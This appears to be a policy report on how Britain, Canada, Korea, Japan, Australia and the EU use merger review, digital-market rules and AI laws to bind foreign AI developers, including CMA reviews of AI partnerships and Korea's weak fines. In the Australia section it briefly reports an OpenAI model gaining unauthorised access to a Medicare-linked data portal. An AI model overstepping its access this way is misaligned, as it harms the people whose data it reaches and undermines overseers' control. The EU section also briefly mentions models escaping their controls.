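Apple limited its dispute with Britain by withdrawing one setting from British users. Companies cannot confine a merger to one country in that way, so merger review lets a mid-sized state influence a decision that applies worldwide. Britain used merger review to change Microsoft's largest acquisition, but its reviews of partnerships between AI developers and big technology companies all ended without conditions.

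### How one country can hold up a worldwide deal

Competition authorities review mergers to stop companies from gaining enough market power to raise prices or shut out rivals. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does this. It first checks whether a deal falls within its powers and whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. If both are true, the CMA can open an in-depth investigation, after which it can block the deal or require changes.

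Suppose a merger would add $3 billion a year to the buyer's profit, $90 million of it from Britain. A six-month delay would cost the buyer $1.5 billion, over thirty times the $45 million the merger would have added in Britain in that time. The buyer may also lose its financing, or owe the seller a fee if the deal misses its deadline.

In theory, the companies could defy the regulator and complete the deal, but they would put all their British business at risk. If Britain supplied 3% of Microsoft's $245 billion revenue in its 2024 financial year, that business brought in about $7 billion. A company that sold little in Britain would risk less by defying the regulator.

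The CMA can also undo a completed merger. As Macfarlanes' *CMA blocks Microsoft's acquisition of Activision* notes, the CMA ordered Meta in October 2022 to sell Giphy, a library of short animated images. Meta had bought Giphy more than two years earlier and sold it for far less than it had paid.

### Microsoft's purchase of Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, which makes the *Call of Duty* games, for about $69 billion. The main concern of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a company's servers and streams to the player's screen. Microsoft already had a majority of this small market, and the CMA feared that it would keep Activision's games from rival services. The CMA had also worried about consoles but dropped that concern a month before its decision.

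The CMA prohibited Microsoft's merger with Activision Blizzard on 26 April 2023. Nine days later, it served both companies with an interim order barring either from buying a stake in the other without the CMA's consent (case timeline, *Microsoft / Activision Blizzard merger inquiry*).

After Britain blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that it was the company's "darkest day" in its four decades in Britain, and that the EU was a more attractive place to start a business. The EU approved the deal in May, after Microsoft promised ten-year licences that let people stream Activision games on rival services. In July an American court refused to halt the deal. Britain was then the main remaining obstacle, and the companies extended their deadline for completing the deal by three months.

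In August Microsoft proposed a new deal in which Ubisoft, a French games publisher, would buy the cloud streaming rights to Activision's existing PC and console games and any it released over the next 15 years. These rights would be exclusive except in the European Economic Area, where Microsoft's promises to the EU still applied. The CMA approved this version on 13 October, and the companies completed the merger the same day.

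A British decision therefore changed who could license *Call of Duty* for streaming in the United States and Japan. But the concession was small compared with the deal, because Microsoft still got Activision's studios and its console and mobile businesses. The American regulator was also trying to block the merger for most of the dispute, which helped the CMA. It is unclear whether Britain could have held out alone for a year.

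Microsoft's anger had faded by that November, when it announced £2.5 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure and Smith called the CMA "tough and fair". The CMA still reviews global deals. *CMA launches antitrust probe into Hollywood's mega merger* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the CMA opened an inquiry in June 2026 into Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

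Frontier developers have mostly raised money by selling minority stakes, often to the same companies that rent them computing power. The CMA can review such a partnership only if it creates a "relevant merger situation", a legal test with three parts.

First, one company must gain control over another, or move to a higher level of control. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to significantly affect the other company's commercial strategy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that strategy, and the highest is legal control through a majority of votes.

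Material influence has no fixed shareholding threshold. Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point* notes that the CMA found Amazon's 16% stake in the delivery company Deliveroo could be enough. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) reports that Microsoft's stake in the French developer Mistral was below 1%, and that the CMA found the companies' other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

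Second, the deal must be large enough in Britain. At the time of the AI reviews in 2024, the target needed British turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of a product or service there. Third, if the CMA wants to refer a completed deal for in-depth investigation, it must do so within four months of the deal's completion or of the important facts becoming known, whichever is later.

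The CMA's four main AI reviews ended for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Why it ended without remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The CMA could review the deal, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined share were too small |
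| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google did not have material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, too long ago to review, and had not since gained control |

Microsoft hired almost all of the staff of Inflection, an American chatbot company, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger because the team could continue its old work inside Microsoft. To reach the 25% share, the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, on the basis that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and rivals could easily copy its features. The decision is a useful precedent because it makes hiring a whole team a less reliable way to avoid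 review.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and become its main cloud provider. It also had the right to consult Anthropic's managers on important business issues. The CMA accepted in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such arrangements can contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether these did, because the deal did not meet the size tests for merger review.

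The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concludes that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. The CMA reviewed both companies' internal documents before reaching this conclusion. Google's stake carried no voting rights or board seat. Google had consultation rights, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels, which made it less dependent on Google.

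### The review of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, had long been its only supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and all of OpenAI's staff in the meantime, so the CMA suspected that Microsoft might now control OpenAI.

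The evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was mixed. Microsoft received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign unless he returned. But OpenAI abandoned a planned collaboration with a software company that competed with Microsoft after raising the plan with Microsoft. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence, and later gave examples of the pressure Microsoft could apply.

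In January 2025 Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) cites this change in concluding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control. The review may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, but OpenAI also badly needed more chips than Microsoft was supplying, so little of the change can be credited to the CMA.

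The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's original influence over OpenAI in 2019, because AI was at an earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI mattered to British consumers, the deadline for a review had passed. Microsoft briefed the CMA about its new $10 billion investment in February 2023, but the CMA decided that the investment had not changed Microsoft's level of control.

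Private contracts make it hard to detect a supplier's influence over an AI developer. The first version of Google's agreement dated from October 2022, but the CMA learned about Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. British law does not generally require companies to notify the CMA of a merger in advance. Even when the CMA finds a contract, it has to work out from emails and strategy papers whether the supplier uses its position to influence the developer.

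The size tests would no longer stop the CMA from reviewing a deal like Amazon's with Anthropic. Parliament raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in 2025, but the GDP-based estimate of Anthropic's British sales is now about $1.6 billion a year. A new "hybrid" test also lets the CMA review some purchases by very large companies even when the two businesses do not overlap. The CMA still cannot revisit an old stake unless the investor gains a higher level of control.

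### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) regulate some large companies without waiting for a merger. The CMA can give a company strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity if the company has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The status lasts five years and does not imply wrongdoing. It allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for one company, and to fine that company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

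Google received this status for search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google received it for their mobile platforms later that month. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes how the CMA turned first to commitments from the companies for mobile platforms. The CMA moved to formal requirements for search.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, is the requirement that affects AI most directly. Google collects web pages for its search engine and also uses them in AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above the ordinary links. Publishers complained that they had too little choice about this. Under the requirement, Google must let them withhold their pages from its AI without losing their place in the ordinary results. It must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their material.

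The main duties took effect on 3 December 2026 and run until October 2030, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. A separate requirement, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), makes Google rank ordinary results, including those in its AI features, by objective criteria.

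The publisher rule protects publishers from any country, but only where Google uses their pages in answers shown to people in Britain. A French newspaper can keep its articles out of AI answers shown in Manchester, though the rule gives it no right to do the same in Paris. Google asked for clarity on this point, and the CMA noted that the company already tracks where its users are. The CMA added one protection that applies outside Britain, meant to stop Google from penalising a publisher's content in other countries because the publisher used the British controls.

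Google can easily ring-fence part of the rule, because when it looks up current web pages to answer a question, it can leave a newspaper out for British users alone. But the rule also covers training, which makes it a case of early forking, because Google seems to need either a separate model for Britain or a shared model trained without the withheld pages. The shared model is much cheaper, so the British rule could slightly change how Google trains models for the whole world.

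Microsoft may be the next company to receive SMS. In its *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, the CMA proposed the status for Microsoft's business software, which has the company's Copilot chatbots built in.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to designate. Anthropic's 2026 sales probably exceed the law's threshold of £25 billion in worldwide turnover, but the CMA would also have to show entrenched market power, which is difficult while many customers can switch quickly between Claude and ChatGPT. The law is therefore better suited to Google and Microsoft, which can use an older product to promote their AI.

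### Canada's amended law and its case against Google

Canada strengthened its Competition Act in stages between 2022 and 2024. If a merger raises concentration past set levels, for example by giving the merged company more than 30% of a market, the companies must now prove that it is not harmful. Parliament also abolished a defence that had allowed harmful mergers if they saved enough money.

Canadian law covers the purchase of a "significant interest" in a business, a term the Competition Bureau interprets in much the same way as material influence. The Bureau has three years to challenge a completed merger that the companies did not notify, compared with Britain's four months. Even three years would have been too short for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, because the period would have ended in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT.

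The largest technology case brought by Canada's Competition Bureau is against Google, over online advertising. Google runs the software that websites use to sell advertising space, the tools that advertisers use to buy it, and the exchange that connects them. In November 2024 the Bureau asked the Competition Tribunal, a specialist court, to find that Google had abused its dominance by tying these products together. The Bureau wants Google to sell off the exchange and the software that websites use, and to pay a penalty.

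The penalty could be up to three times the benefit that Google gained or, if nobody can reasonably calculate that, 3% of its worldwide revenue. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, 3% would be about $10.5 billion, compared with Korea's fine of about $32 million on Google over app payments. Google responded in part by challenging the penalty under Canada's constitution.

A forced sale of Google's ad exchange would be as hard to confine to Canada as a merger, but Canada is unlikely to decide the outcome alone. An American judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher software and exchanges, and the EU fined it over similar conduct that September. Canada gets most of what it wants if the American court orders a sale, but Google will resist a Canadian order much harder if the court does not.

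Canada's Competition Bureau reviews mergers confidentially and publishes explanations for only some of them, so outsiders can learn less about its treatment of AI deals than about that of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

### Pressure on the CMA to favour growth

British ministers have pressed the CMA to consider economic growth since at least the Activision case. In May 2023 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said regulators should understand their wider responsibilities for growth. The Labour government went further in January 2025, when it removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* reports that the government faulted Bokkerink for not sharing its strategic direction.

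The OpenAI decision followed six weeks later. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected political pressure had influenced it. The timing does not show whether it did, because Microsoft announced its looser terms with OpenAI on the same day the chair's removal became public. The law probably explains most of the result, since the three 2024 reviews had also ended without remedies before he left.

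In January 2026 the UK government proposed writing narrower definitions of material influence and share of supply into legislation, and replacing the independent panels that decide in-depth cases with committees of the CMA's board. In *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, Paul, Weiss asks why such a large change is necessary when CMA interventions have already fallen sharply. In May the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would give the board a role in these decisions (Menon, 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*).

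The case for clearer tests is reasonable, because a company cannot easily plan an investment if the regulator can choose almost any measure of market share. But narrower tests would make AI partnerships even harder to review, and making the regulator less independent would weaken Britain's bargaining position. In 2023 Microsoft could complain to ministers about the Activision decision, but ministers could not reverse it. If companies believe ministers can influence a decision, they have more reason to threaten to cancel investments. American objections to digital market rules add to that pressure.

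### Safety conditions

Competition law gives the CMA little room to regulate how developers train or secure their models. In a merger case, remedies have to address the loss of competition. For example, when the CMA reviewed Google's relationship with Anthropic, it considered whether Google could influence the company through the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to keep it to its public mission. The CMA noted that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no trustee had worked at Google, but it had no reason to assess whether the trust made Anthropic safer.

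Conduct requirements have similar limits. Each must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and must fit a closed list of permitted types. An order to test a model for dangerous abilities before release would be very hard to fit into that list. The CMA's draft publisher rule referred to figures on how factually accurate Google's AI answers were, but the CMA dropped even this modest demand from the final version. It accepted that publishing such figures could put Google at a disadvantage if its rivals did not have to do the same. Google must still explain what it does to check accuracy.

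Consumer law, which the CMA also enforces, deals somewhat more directly with safety. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, in Britain on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) reports that after several weeks of talks Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA also expects suppliers of such agents to make customers' safety central to their design. These duties protect a product's users but would do little for someone harmed by another person's misuse of the product.

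British ministers could widen merger review by adding AI safety to the public interest grounds for intervening in a merger. The law lets them add grounds with Parliament's approval, as they did for financial stability in 2008 and for public health emergencies in 2020. They could then attach safety conditions to a merger, but only if a developer proposed one, and a developer that grows by building data centres and selling shares to the public may never do so.

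The CMA might help more by clarifying how developers may cooperate. An agreement among rivals to delay releasing their models until they had finished certain tests could break competition law, because it would restrict what customers can buy. In 2023 the CMA published guidance on when competitors may cooperate on environmental goals. Similar guidance on AI safety would not force any developer to cooperate, but it would remove one reason to refuse.

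## Writing AI laws that bind foreign developers

Competition law gives Britain little power over how developers train or secure their models, so a government that wants such power needs a law written for AI. South Korea has had one since January 2026. It covers foreign developers and some of what they do before release, but its largest fine is about $22,500 and the government has mostly postponed enforcement. Japan's law has no fines, Canada's bill failed, and Britain and Australia are still deciding what to pass. The EU's AI Act is much stronger than the South Korean and Japanese laws.

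### What the law has to contain

Suppose a developer in California sells a chatbot to Australians over the web and has no staff, office or bank account in Australia. An Australian law has to state when it applies to such a firm. It could apply to any firm with Australian users or sales, wherever the firm keeps its servers.

Many laws require a foreign firm to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company inside the country that receives and answers official letters from the regulator. Without one, a dispute can stall over whether the firm ever received an order.

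The law also needs a duty clear enough for an official to tell when the developer has broken it, and a way to check. Anyone in Sydney can easily check whether a generated video has a label. A duty to protect a model from theft is much harder to check because the evidence is in California, so the regulator has to demand documents, test the model or rely on the developer's word.

Finally, breaking the law has to cost the developer more than obeying it. Appointing a representative does not ensure this, because a law firm that accepts letters for a developer holds none of the developer's money.

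### What Korea requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 4, it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The lawyer 이 (2026) concludes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a foreign firm that offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users is subject to the Act even if its servers and offices are outside Korea.

Some of the duties require a firm to tell users that a product uses AI and to label what the product generates. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, images, video and audio that people could mistake for real need a clear label, while other generated content can carry an invisible label in the file's metadata. Personal or non-commercial use is exempt. A developer can meet these duties for Korean users alone.

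The Act sets further duties for "high-impact" AI, defined as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. The fields listed in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment. These duties depend on how someone uses a model, so if a Seoul bank used Claude to screen loan applicants, the bank would probably have to do much of the compliance work.

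Article 32 is the part that reaches development conduct. As 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the developer must find, assess and reduce risks during both development and operation, set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The duty applies only to a system that meets three conditions together:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
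- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Large American developers can do this easily, while most Korean ones probably cannot, so the duty is likely to fall mainly on foreign firms. The other two conditions are less precise. A developer could admit to using that much computing and still argue that its system poses no broad and serious risk, and the ministry would have to prove otherwise using information that the developer holds.

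Critics in Korea also say the Act leaves it unclear who owes which duties and lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Some of these gaps may close, because the government's AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

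Complying with Article 32 should cost an American developer little. California already makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and starting in 2027 New York will require safety policies and incident reports. A developer could adapt much of that work for the Korean government. Article 32 may therefore change little about how the developer trains a model, but it gives the government its own report and a legal basis for asking questions about that report.

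### Domestic representatives in Korea

An AI firm without an address or office in Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any one of four tests:

| Test | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $750 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) |
| Korean users, averaged over the last three months of the previous year | 1 million a day |
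| Earlier penalties | A fine for ignoring an order from the ministry |

Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was about six times the first threshold. The threshold for AI revenue is low enough to cover many smaller companies.

The representative submits the results of the safety work under Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps the developer meet its duties for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the paperwork is accurate and current. It can be a person or a company of any nationality with an address in Korea. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the Act treats the developer as having broken it, but the ministry still has to collect any fine from a company abroad.

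According to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its registration by 7 August 2026. Google had applied and was correcting its filing, and OpenAI had not finished. The science ministry planned to meet the main foreign developers before the end of the year to ask about the delays and urge them to register.

OpenAI had signed a cooperation agreement with Korea's AI Safety Institute in June, so it was not avoiding the government (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). People in the industry thought foreign firms saw no urgency in registering because they were already talking to officials. Some firms may also have been waiting for a bill that would change the rules on representatives. Both explanations are plausible, but they suggest that the legal duty itself added little pressure.

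It is not entirely clear which firms the duty covers, because Article 36 applies to firms without an address or office in Korea, and several large developers have Korean subsidiaries. In the ministry's view, the answer depends on who actually runs the service. If the American parent runs it, the parent may need a representative even though it owns a company in Seoul.

A subsidiary makes a better representative than a law firm because it has its own staff and a business to protect. Korea's data protection law has given subsidiaries priority since October 2025. Before then, regulators found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named a law firm or another separate company. The regulators recommended that they name the subsidiary. The pending bill would give subsidiaries a similar priority under the AI Basic Act.

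OpenAI may soon need a Korean representative under consumer law as well. Korea's Fair Trade Commission will require large foreign platforms to appoint one by 21 January 2027. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies the rule covers. The commission will run a three-month grace period, but firms must still appoint a representative by the deadline. An official said firms that failed to comply would face immediate investigation.

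### Korean fines and the grace period

The largest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $22,500. Anthropic earns that much in about nine seconds at its sales rate of about $80 billion a year. Its Korean sales would match the fine in about 15 minutes, using the GDP-based estimate of $0.8 billion a year.

The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, about $15,000, whether it is the first violation or the third. 이, the lawyer, points out that this rules out a lighter penalty for a first violation. The lack of a lighter penalty may matter to a small company, but a frontier developer could easily pay a Seoul law firm more than the fine to act as its representative.

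According to the American law firm Cooley (2026), the ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list breaking the safety duty itself. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry would apparently have to order it to do one and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

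The ministry can also order a firm to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the fine for disobeying is again at most 30 million won. A developer could pay the fine and keep selling the service unless the government were prepared to block it.

For now the ministry is not imposing these fines in ordinary cases. It has announced a grace period of at least a year, ending on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The US government's International Trade Administration says it may not apply in exceptional cases. Enforcement in 2026 has therefore consisted mostly of guidance, a help desk and reminders to register.

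Critics think this defeats the purpose of the law. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the ministry's documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government responds that it wants to get companies to comply, not to punish them. It also wants to help Korean AI firms grow. A large fine would be harder for them to ignore than for a foreign developer, because their staff and money are in Korea.

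The grace period is easier to defend than the fine. A new regulator needs time to explain an unclear law, and developers need time to comply. But when the grace period ends, the maximum fine will still be too small to matter to any frontier developer. If parliament replaced it with a fine of 3% of Korean sales, the maximum for Anthropic would be about $24 million, roughly a thousand times the current maximum.

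### Japan's choice of cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in mid-2025, imposes no fines. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), Article 7 states that any business that develops, provides or uses AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes this duty as non-binding. The Act does not require foreign firms to appoint a representative or set a computing threshold.

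The government is to write guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, it must also analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice based on what it finds. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish information about a business that fails to cooperate. For a company that wants contracts with Japanese banks and ministries, such bad publicity could easily cost more than $22,500.

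In October 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to stop infringing copyright because its video app, Sora 2, was producing clips that closely resembled characters from Japanese animation. OpenAI had promised rights holders more control a week earlier, after complaints from several countries, so it is hard to tell how much difference Japan's request made.

Officially, the law is meant to make Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI" while still reducing the risks, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*. Guidelines also have some practical advantages. Officials can revise them in months when the technology changes, and a developer has less reason to hide problems from a government that cannot fine it. Japan's copyright, privacy and criminal laws still apply to AI. The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working and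 respond to its findings, so Japan could add binding duties later.

A weakness of relying on publicity is that the government has to know about a problem before it can publicise it. Anyone can see that a video app copies a cartoon character, but only a developer's own staff may know that its model is poorly secured, and the Act gives officials no power to make them produce documents. The government could ask, but a firm that refused would break no rule that carries a penalty.

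Japan is willing to penalize technology firms in other areas. Its smartphone law allows the competition regulator to charge Apple and Google 20% of their relevant sales. Japan wrote that law after years of evidence about how app stores worked, and it may prefer to wait for similar evidence on AI. If a serious incident comes first, however, it will have little formal leverage.

### Canada's failed bill and its successors

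Canada was the first of these states to try to pass a binding AI law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the Governor General end the session of Parliament.

AIDA would have required firms responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output. They would also have had to monitor whether their measures worked, keep records, publish a plain description of each system and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a firm to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

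In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that covered general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. They would have directly regulated how developers built these systems, by requiring them to assess and reduce the risks before making a system available and to test whether their measures worked.

Under AIDA, fines could have reached C$10 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, for breaking the main duties, and C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences. But AIDA did not require foreign firms to appoint a representative, so Ottawa might have struggled to deliver an order to a developer with nobody in Canada.

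Critics objected that the original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so nobody could tell what Parliament was being asked to approve. They also objected that the industry ministry, whose job is to promote Canadian AI, would have enforced the law.

The next government did not revive AIDA. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the country would put less weight on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. Canada still has a voluntary code from 2023 and a government institute that studies AI safety, but neither can compel a developer to do anything.

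Online safety law may reach AI services sooner. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year without telling the police. The disclosure gave ministers a strong reason to want rules for chatbots.

Whether Canada's 2026 online safety bill, C-34, can bind foreign AI developers depends on how it defines a regulated service. Its predecessor, C-63, which died along with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), covered sites where users share content with one another. That definition fits Facebook but not a chatbot that answers one person in private. It would apply more easily to a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X. Even a definition that included ChatGPT would mostly govern how the product treats people in Canada, not how the model is trained or secured.

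### British and Australian plans

Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory power to demand access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous model.

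Ministers seem to disagree about how much a British law could do. In October the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services from AI threats (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article on an opinion site, reports that a new clause in the bill would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

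In early December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said Britain could not slow the most advanced AI with domestic legislation (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also warned that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Developers will find it easier to threaten to withdraw now that a minister has publicly warned that Britain could lose access.

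Australia is moving in the opposite direction. On 10 November 2026 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards for all frontier developers operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that developers will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties". The plan followed an incident in June in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

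This is a fairly pure form of conditional market access. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* had already described a speech by Albanese in July as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. The government has not said how large the penalties will be or when it will introduce the bill (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*). A narrow definition of "operating" in Australia could exclude a developer that only sells subscriptions online.

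### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has all five parts of a binding law and is backed by a much larger market. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their facilities from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the example cluster would reach in about three days.

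Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $80 billion, the maximum is $2.4 billion, more than 100,000 times Korea's.

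The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market. A developer that trained a powerful model and used it only inside its own laboratory could therefore argue that it had no obligations under the Act, even though the model could still escape its controls or be stolen.

Korea could copy the Commission's powers to demand documents and test models, but copying the fine would achieve less than one would expect from its size. A fine of $2.4 billion would be three times Anthropic's estimated yearly sales in Korea, and about six times the margin on them if that margin is 50%. A developer with few assets in Korea would sooner leave than pay it. A country can threaten a firm that can leave with no more than the loss of its market, so a fine larger than the market's value to the firm adds nothing to the threat. Korea's maximum fine could still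 rise more than 10,000-fold before it reached that value.

### Which conduct each law reaches

Every law or plan here except Britain's existing law makes some demand about how companies develop AI, but only the EU can currently back such a demand with a penalty that a frontier developer would notice.

| Law or plan | Local conduct | Product design | Development conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
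| Korea: AI Basic Act, in force | Appoint a representative; tell users about AI | Label generated content; manage risks in high-impact systems | Assess and reduce risks in the largest models; report the results |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act, in force | Cooperate with the government, without fines | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines |
| Canada: AIDA, failed in 2025 | Publish descriptions; report serious harm | Reduce harm and bias in high-impact systems | Assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose systems before release |
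| Britain: no general AI law | Existing consumer and online safety law | Existing consumer and online safety law | Testing only with the developer's consent |
| Australia: plan of November 2026 | Report incidents to the government | A planned "digital duty of care" requiring safety by design | Independent evaluation; security controls during development |
| EU: AI Act, in force in stages | Appoint a representative; report serious incidents | Mark generated content; meet standards for high-risk systems | Test the largest models, reduce their risks and protect them from cyberattack |

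## Enforcing orders against companies abroad

A regulator may be unable to collect even a large fine from a developer that keeps its staff and money in another country. By October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had fined 11 online services a total of more than £7 million and received £135,000. Australia's planned law for frontier developers could be hard to enforce for the same reason against any firm that sells there only online.

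### Three legal powers

Lawyers distinguish three powers a state may have over conduct abroad: making rules, deciding cases and enforcing the results. A state can often use the first two without anyone's help. Australia's parliament can require a Californian developer to protect its models from theft, as long as the wording makes clear that the law applies abroad. If the developer breaks the law, an Australian court can hear the case once the regulator has properly served the court papers, and it can order a fine of A$50 million even if the firm does not appear. But international law forbids one state's officers to act in another without its consent, so Australian bailiffs have no authority to collect the fine in San Francisco.

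A regulator can collect a fine most easily from property inside the country. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) describes the British procedure, in which Ofcom asks a court to confirm that the firm owes the money, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the firm's British assets. If the firm has none, Ofcom has to look for assets and responsible individuals abroad, sometimes with the help of foreign police or private investigators. Some firms make this harder by incorporating in places that publish little about who owns a company.

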